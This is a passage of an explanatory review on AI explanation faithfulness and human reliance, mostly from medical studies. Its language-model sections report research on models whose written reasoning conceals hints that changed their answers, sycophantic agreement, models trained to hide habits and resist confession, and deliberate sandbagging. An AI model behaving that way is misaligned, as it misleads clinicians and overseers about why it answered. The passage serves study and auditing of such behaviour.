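Developers can also regenerate the explanation after a trivial change, such as a slightly brighter image or a new random seed. If the explanation changes a lot while the output stays the same, a clinician should not rely on its details. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model, since a tool that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable. Some instability also reflects the model accurately. For example, if a model switches to a different rule at age 65, explanations for patients aged 64 and 66 should differ.

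Comparing explanation methods can reveal problems but not resolve them. He and colleagues applied SHAP to their insulin model alongside integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input as the inputs change from a baseline to the values in the case being explained. Age had no significant association with the dose according to SHAP, and kidney function had none according to integrated gradients. The researchers counted both results against the explanation methods because the results contradicted medical knowledge. But the model might have been using age or kidney function poorly, in which case the surprising explanation would have been the faithful one.

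Three specialists reviewed the explanations of the model's insulin recommendations, and engineers turned their objections into constraints on the explanation algorithm. The proportion of explanation items that experts judged correct in every respect rose from 52.5 to 74.3 per cent. But the experts compared the items with medical knowledge, not with the model's behaviour, so the improvement was in plausibility. In one case, a patient's dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and their blood glucose had then risen after lunch. The original explanation showed this combination as lowering the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense, and a constraint changed the explanation to show it as raising the dose. If the model really had lowered the dose for that reason, the constraint hid a dangerous fault from the doctor.

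The most informative check is to plant a known fault in the model. A developer could add a small mark to the corner of every training X-ray that shows pneumonia, then confirm that the model relies on the mark by checking that its predictions fail when the mark is removed. A faithful heatmap should highlight that corner. Unlike the other checks, this one provides a right answer to compare the explanation with. But success with one fault doesn't guarantee success with another. A heatmap that reveals a mark in a corner would still not reveal that the model had misread a patch of lung, so the planted fault should resemble the one that would cause the harm.

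### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models that people can read directly. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader doesn't know which. She also disputed the belief that readable models are generally less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as age or number of previous arrests.

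He and colleagues take the more common view that simple models may perform worse on complex problems. A hospital can settle this for a particular task by training a simple model and a complex one and comparing them. If the simple model makes more mistakes, the harm from those mistakes counts against it.

A readable model removes doubt about faithfulness, but people can still misread it. Even with the bank's formula, which is about as readable as a model can be, someone who notices the term 4*a* may think that the missed payment added 4 points to the second applicant's score, when taking it away would lower the score by 6. Correlated inputs can also mislead readers. A formula for house prices may give the number of bedrooms a negative weight because, among houses with the same floor area, an extra bedroom means smaller rooms. A reader could easily conclude that buyers dislike bedrooms. A model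 can also be too large to follow in the time available. No doctor could follow a decision tree with 500 branches in half a minute, even though every branch is visible.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Nobody can read a large language model directly, but the model can write out reasons for its answer, and fluent reasons may persuade people whether or not they are faithful. The usual test of faithfulness is a version of the planted fault. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer and count how often the stated reasoning mentions the hint. An explanation that doesn't mention it omits something that affected the answer.

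Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023, when they found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert changed language models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so readers can't assume that detailed reasoning is faithful.

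Newer measurements vary far more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7 per cent of cases, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, to 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's type and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. A hospital therefore cannot assume that one model's reasons are as faithful as another's, and it should repeat the test when it changes models.

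How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of "sycophancy" hints, which exploit language models' tendency to agree with a suggested answer. Such hints are common in ordinary use, as when a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" If the model agrees because of the doctor's suggestion but cites the patient's fever and cough, the doctor will mistake the model's answer for an independent opinion.

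These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance. The ranking of models with close scores is therefore uncertain, and part of the gap between the 2025 and 2026 figures may come from the classification method. The choice of hint can also distort the result. In Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, which Young summarises, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

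Which text the decision-maker sees also matters. Reasoning models often produce a long working text before a shorter answer, and many products mainly show the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the working text with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
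| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two-thirds of the visible answers left out the hint, although the working text usually mentioned it. The study searched for keywords, which can show that the hint was mentioned but not that it was acknowledged as the reason for the answer, so the working text may disclose the hint's influence less often than the results suggest. Even so, a doctor who sees only the answer misses most of the available evidence that something else influenced it.

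In another test, similar to deleting inputs, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. How much the answer depended on the steps varied considerably by task. Baker and colleagues have argued that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it is not fully faithful, because it may reveal signs of dangerous behaviour. Someone watching for misconduct can act on an occasional warning, but a clinician who weighs the stated reasons needs them to be the ones that led to the answer.

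### What wrong explanations do to people

Several experiments have given people deliberately wrong explanations. In most of them, the explanations were wrong because they contained false statements, did not fit the advice or were irrelevant to the problem. An explanation with any of these defects can still be faithful to a faulty model, so the experiments measure the effect of unfaithfulness only indirectly.

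Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group worked alone. The other three received AI advice that was always correct, but one group got no explanation with it, one got a correct explanation and one got an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations mentioned features that were visible in the picture but described the wrong style. Afterwards everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

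| Support during the task | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The advice was always right, so anyone who followed it would have scored 100 per cent. People who saw incorrect explanations rejected it more often than people who saw correct ones, and their accuracy during the task was lower by a statistically significant margin. The paper's abstract also claims that incorrect explanations impaired people's later ability to do the task, but the evidence for this is weaker. Accuracy afterwards was nine points lower than with correct explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085), and only two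 points lower than with advice alone. The clearest lasting damage was to understanding, as people who had read incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had received advice alone. A trainee could suffer the same setback even if every decision they made with the AI was correct, and a study that measured only those decisions would not detect it.

A wrong explanation can also do some good when the advice is wrong. In *Imperfections of XAI* (*ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*, 2025), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues had 136 people identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and each person saw three cases of each of the four combinations. Some participants received explanations in words, while others saw the three images that the system ranked as most similar. The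 researchers counted these images as an incorrect explanation if at least two showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

Incorrect explanations made people less likely to abandon a wrong answer for right advice. But with the example images, expert birdwatchers who had started with the right answer resisted wrong advice 57 per cent of the time when the explanation was incorrect and 29 per cent when it was correct. The correct explanations showed three pictures of the species the AI had named, which made its mistake look well founded, while the incorrect ones showed a mixture of species, which gave the experts a reason to doubt it. The mixture may even have faithfully reflected confusion in the model. Across all cases, the correctness of explanations had no significant effect on how accurate people were with the AI's help. But the study deliberately made the AI wrong in half of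 the cases. A more accurate AI would give wrong advice less often, so incorrect explanations would compare less favourably with correct ones.

People do not always notice that an explanation is bad. In a 2024 study, *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot. Some correct answers came with irrelevant explanations. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but said the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. Students solved significantly fewer puzzles when a correct answer had a misleading explanation than when it had a sound one, and the weakest students lost the most. Their confidence did not differ significantly between the two cases. Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory, and the two kinds of explanation accompanied different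 puzzles, so a difference in difficulty might account for part of the result.

The insulin study comes closest to testing unfaithful explanations on doctors. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, and He and colleagues compared their choices with an expert panel's. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose alone and 0.89 with an explanation added, although the last improvement was not significant. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases, so that the share attributed to one input appeared beside another. The benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss. The effect was worst for junior doctors, the group whose accuracy had improved with the genuine explanations. The article's text gives no figures for the size of the loss, and the clinicians always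 worked through the conditions in the same order. Specialists had also made sure that the shuffled explanations were medically implausible, so the clinicians had some chance of noticing the problem, which they would not have had if an explanation were medically sound but misdescribed the model.

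## Using explanations to find faults in a model

The clinicians who received shuffled insulin explanations could not experiment on the model. Developers and auditors can, so they can test any suspicion that an explanation raises. The work goes in this order:

1. Collect explanations for many cases, including some that the model got wrong.
2. Look for inputs that affect the output but should not, such as a letter printed on an X-ray.
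3. State the suspicion as something a test could refute, for example that this letter makes the model more likely to report disease.
4. Change only that input, and see whether the output changes more than it does after similar changes elsewhere. Alternatively, test the model on new data in which the input no longer accompanies the disease.
5. If the suspicion holds, repair the model or withdraw it.
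6. Retest the repaired model on cases in which the fault would show.

Deciding which inputs should not matter takes knowledge of the subject. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), which reviews ways to detect unusual behaviour in medical models, warns that unusual reasoning may still be clinically valid.

Altering inputs realistically can take a lot of work, so it helps to screen suspicions first. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by examining cases in which the suspected cue is present but points to the wrong answer. For the pneumonia model that recognised an emergency-room device, these would be patients without pneumonia who were scanned on that device. If the model reports pneumonia in 30 per cent of them but in only 5 per cent of healthy patients scanned elsewhere, the result is consistent with the suspicion. But emergency patients may have other lung problems that the model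 mistakes for pneumonia, so the auditor still has to alter the device's signature and run the model again.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Another model in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

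The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project needed to know how likely these patients were to die if they were not admitted. A hospital that followed the model could have sent patients with asthma home, even though their low death rate depended on hospital treatment.

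More testing would not have exposed the fault. The asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care and tended to survive, so the model's low risk scores for them were correct. A separate error rate for asthmatics would also have been low. The team found the fault because someone read the rule and, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting.

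The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could correct it by changing one weight.

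Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model that was still readable on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds together one graph for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before changing the model.

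Developers could repair the model by deleting its asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk, but testing the repair is harder. The repaired model would probably do slightly worse on the old data, because asthmatics in those hospitals did survive more often. A developer who kept only the changes that improved test results would put the fault back. A proper test would need data from asthmatics who had gone without intensive care, and Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, notes that collecting such data would be unethical. The repair therefore has to rest on medical judgement.

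This is the best-known success in using explanations to find a model's faults, but it didn't involve heatmaps or SHAP values. It is stronger evidence for using models that people can read directly than for explaining models that they can't.

### Printed marks on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built and audited similar models. They had to build their own because researchers had published instructions for making their models instead of the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

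In the usual training data, the 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from.

An ordinary test gave the first evidence of a fault when the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps, which highlighted the lungs in some images but also arrows, image edges and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. They then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, at most four had a larger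 effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also showed how a faulty model could pass a test at another hospital. Their networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at both old and new sites. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both, a model that partly detected men would still do well. They concluded that developers should explain a model before clinicians use it. But a heatmap is poorly suited to revealing that a model relies on sex, because sex has no single location in an X-ray. A higher false-positive rate among healthy men than among healthy women would be a clearer sign.

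The audit did not repair the models. Janizek told Physics World that changing their architecture made little difference, whereas collecting better data made a large one. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, repaired a model by training it on human explanations. Their system rated surgeons' skill from videos and highlighted the frames that mattered, but the highlights matched human raters' choices better for some groups of surgeons than for others. After the researchers trained it to highlight the frames that the raters had marked, both its highlights and its ratings improved, including at hospitals that had supplied no training data. The better ratings suggest that the training changed the model itself, as the constraints in the insulin study did, and not just its explanations.

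### Confirming a suspected fault and discovering an unknown one

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to be suspicious of text on X-rays, because earlier research had found pneumonia models relying on it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may have no such lead. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters.

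The researchers planted a cue in the training images for one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one task, the model estimated age from X-rays of hands, and the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85 per cent of them to the marked class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10 per cent.

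When an image contained the tag, heatmaps of both the faulty model and the sound one highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty model and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the sound one. On photographs of dogs, the two ranges overlapped. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

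They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some received a warning that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Help given | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
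|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method worked for people who had received no warning. Each type of explanation did lower the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is slightly better than that conclusion suggests. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant had not rejected the model, and the training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how strongly an output depends on a concept someone has specified, so in practice an auditor would have to think of the tag before testing for it.

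*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare explanation methods on cues not named in advance, and argues that some methods may detect them. But even if explanations of faulty and sound models differ measurably, an auditor who has only a faulty model must notice the problem without a sound one to compare it with.

False alarms remain a problem in newer work. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs. A watermark was a useful cue for one group of models, appearing on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, and useless for another, appearing on half of each. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in both groups. Whether the watermark had been a useful cue explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in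 its importance. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, produced similar pictures. An auditor who relied on these heatmaps would have suspected both groups of models of using the watermark, though only the first did.

### Searches for planted faults in language models

Experiments increasingly use language models. In an "auditing game", researchers train a model to have a hidden habit, and investigators who don't know the habit try to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that three of four human teams succeeded in an earlier game. For their own study, they built 56 models, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator was an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5.

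With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator found the habit in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Its best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal workings, the closest equivalent to explanations, helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on the groups with the strongest training against confession they lowered it by more than three percentage points. One of these tools pushed the models towards honesty, and they often admitted to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

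These figures overstate how well every tool works, because all 56 models had a planted habit and the investigator could make ten guesses, of which only one had to be right. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also tested an AI auditor on a model without a planted habit. After reading 50 of the model's answers to direct questions, the auditor wrongly reported a hidden habit 92 per cent of the time. With two other ways of prompting the model, the false-alarm rate was about half. Most of the false alarms described something vague, such as a wish to keep users engaged.

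A high detection rate can therefore be of little use when false reports are common. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), language models told to report planted hints reported all of them, but they also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials that contained none. If one question in ten contained a hint, only about 14 per cent of the reports would be correct.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, found several promising techniques only after the investigators had learned which models were faulty. The paper warns that this is weak evidence that the techniques would have worked in a blind search. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that success at finding planted habits may not carry over to faults that arise naturally.

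### Cheaper checks

Some ordinary tests detect faults without explaining the model. Clark and colleagues exposed the watermark problem by testing on new images in which the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for the models that had learned the cue but stayed at 0.89 for those trained on balanced images. Developers can also check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models used to test whether a single property, such as sharpness, separates the positive from the negative X-rays in a data set. This method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public COVID-19 data set but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

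These checks miss different faults:

| Fault | Testing at another site | Error rates by subgroup | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk | Misses it if asthmatics there also receive intensive care | Miss it | Reveal it if the model is readable |
| A COVID-19 model relies on side markers | Shows that something is wrong | Reveal it only if someone has recorded the markers | Suggest the cause |
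| A COVID-19 model relies on the patient's sex | Misses it if sex and disease are linked there too | Reveal it | Heatmaps probably miss it |
| An animal classifier relies on a watermark | Reveals it if the watermark no longer accompanies dogs | Reveal it only if someone has recorded the watermarks | Heatmaps highlight the watermark in sound models too |

An auditor should start with the ordinary tests, which also show how much a fault affects accuracy. Explanations are then most useful when a test has failed and nobody knows why, as with the COVID-19 models, or when the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, as in the asthma case.

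Explanations may also reveal a fault before test accuracy does. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the share of zebras in the training images that carried a watermark. Heatmaps summarised over many test images clearly highlighted the watermark once about 15 per cent of the zebras carried it, whereas test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25 per cent. All the models were explained on the same watermarked images, so the watermark's visibility alone cannot account for the change in the heatmaps. However, the researchers had added the watermark themselves, so they knew where to look.

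## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

A clinician with a patient waiting usually cannot test the model as an auditor can, and must judge from a single case whether its advice is wrong. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles on whether explanations improve people's decisions. All the studies used classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed answers, and Haag measured performance as the share of correct choices. Haag compared AI advice with explanations to no support, with data from about 4,600 people, and to AI advice alone, with data from about 7,700.

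| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – with feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – with examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
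| – with counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

A standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 15 percentage points. The difference of 0.52 between explained advice and no support would then be about 8 points, and the difference of 0.09 between explained advice and AI-only support would be a little over 1 point. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained advice would outscore a random person with no support 64 per cent of the time, and a random person with AI-only support 53 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

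Most of the gain therefore comes from the advice, and weak research methods may account for part of the rest. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups and whether they excluded many participants from the analysis. Explanations appeared more beneficial in studies with a higher risk of bias. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the pooled benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

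Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, but the intervals for examples and counterfactual explanations are wide, so one type could still be moderately better than another. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies of clinicians, reports a difference. In several of those studies, clinicians did better with example-based explanations or explanations built on medical concepts, whereas feature attributions more often improved only their opinion of the system. The review describes this evidence as methodologically fragile.

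Even a reliable gain in accuracy would not show that people rejected more wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and people accept 80 per cent of its advice whether it is right or wrong. An explanation then makes the AI look more competent, and people accept 85 per cent of both right and wrong advice. They accept four more pieces of right advice and one more piece of wrong advice, so their accuracy rises from 68 to 71 per cent although overreliance has increased. If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points, this gain would be a standardised effect of 0.2, about twice Haag's pooled figure. Total harm would still rise if accepting a piece of wrong advice did more than four times as much damage as rejecting a piece of right advice.

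### Experiments that separate right advice from wrong

Experiments are more informative when they report results for right and wrong advice separately, because overall accuracy does not distinguish better judgement from blind deference. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that participants could not do better simply by accepting every answer. Participants decided whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, summarise that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. On questions the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have without it. Fok and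 Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, add that people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but that this was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The trial that supplied the pneumonia case enrolled 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. They assessed two cases without AI, then three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone. Accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows the change in percentage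 points with each kind of support.

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore provides no good evidence that the explanations helped, but it does not show that they were useless. A gain of 7.2 points would restore almost two-thirds of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model. The explanations are very unlikely to restore all of it, since clinicians who saw them were still much less accurate than they had been unaided.

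The same figures can be used to estimate how often a model could mislead clinicians before they would be better off without it. Without explanations, clinicians' average accuracy would fall below the unaided level if the AI's advice was as misleading as the biased model's in more than 20 per cent of cases. With explanations, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Both thresholds are as uncertain as the estimates used to calculate them.

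Treatment decisions are harder to score, because doctors often disagree about the right treatment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases. Some came with no help, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and a simple feature attribution. The AI's recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from those chosen without help, compared with 85 ml an hour when the explanation was added. For the vasopressor, the shift was the same with or without the explanation.

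There was no agreed correct dose, so these shifts could have been improvements or mistakes, but they show that the explanations barely changed the AI's influence. One possible reason is that the doctors hardly used them. They spent 79 seconds on a case with the recommendation alone and 83 seconds with an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some said the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point to other studies in which clinicians struggled with wrong advice. In one, only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with an AI's mistake about a skin problem. In another, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations for psychiatric medication.

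In a later study by the same group, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a simulation suite. The physicians chose a dose, saw a safe or deliberately unsafe recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change the dose. If explanations help people catch unsafe advice, physicians should study them more closely when the advice looks dangerous.

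Physicians made an average of 962 gaze fixations on the whole AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones, and the study was too small to tell whether this was a real difference. The physicians may have recognised a dangerous dose from the number alone. They rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings did not correlate with how often they looked at the explanations for any of the four types. A hospital that surveyed its staff about usefulness would therefore learn little about whether they were using an explanation.

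### Automatic deference

One account of these failures is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine its content. On this account, an explanation meant to prompt slow, deliberate thinking instead prompts fast, effortless thinking. An experiment on non-clinical problems, which Nagendran and colleagues cite in their dosing study, supports this. Advice shifted people's answers more when it came with an explanation, and the quality of the explanation made no difference.

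In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, published in June 2026, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for the beliefs behind such deference. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which the researchers made wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw a SHAP explanation. Over the 12 tasks, participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice 1.0 times on average, and replaced a wrong answer with right advice only 0.6 times. The advice therefore did more harm than good, as might be expected when it was no more accurate than chance.

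People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, seeing the AI as transparent was directly associated with abandoning fewer right answers. But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with abandoning more right answers. The harmful effects through these beliefs (0.43 on the model's scale) outweighed the helpful direct effect (−0.26). Seeing the AI as transparent did not significantly help people correct their own mistakes through either belief.

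This evidence against explanations is weaker than it may appear. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the tasks, so people who had already deferred to the AI may have justified themselves by describing it as competent. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning right answers was 0.105, which is not statistically significant in a sample of 200. The study shows how an explanation might lead people to abandon correct judgements, but not that explanations did so overall.

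Other results are hard to explain by deference alone. If explanations were generally persuasive regardless of their content, they should have increased the AI's influence on the intensive-care doctors, but they did not. They should also have made the biased model in the pneumonia trial more damaging, but the estimated damage was slightly smaller with explanations. Deference may depend on the person and the task, in which case designers need to know when people are willing to check the AI's advice.

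### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people choose, perhaps without realising it, between relying on the AI and engaging with the task. Relying takes no effort but carries the risk of an error. Engaging means either solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer, possibly with the help of an explanation. A simple version of the idea is that checking is worthwhile when

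*e* × *v* > *c*

where *e* is the probability that the advice is wrong, *v* is what the decision-maker would lose by accepting wrong advice, and *c* is the effort of checking. This assumes that a check catches every error. An explanation can reduce overreliance by lowering *c*, but only if it lowers *c* enough to change the person's choice.

This would explain many of the disappointing results. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients with an estimate for each. Checking the list was about as hard as making the estimate. Similarly, reading an AI's argument about a logic question can take as long as working out the answer.

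Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people had managed alone in pilot studies. In some conditions, it also drew a line from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

The line showing the route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve, it reduced overreliance, and people also became more accurate. A second study replaced the line with written directions for the same route ("left, left, up, right"). Overreliance was higher than with the line and about the same as with no explanation. In a third version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15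 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. That group was small and the comparison exploratory, but the result suggests that people will reject wrong advice when the error is obvious.

The last two studies examined what people would gain from checking the AI's advice. Overreliance fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. When people could give up part of their pay to have an explanation, they valued the line more in a harder maze than in an easy one, and they valued it more than written directions. If overreliance were entirely automatic, neither pay nor the maze's difficulty should have had much effect.

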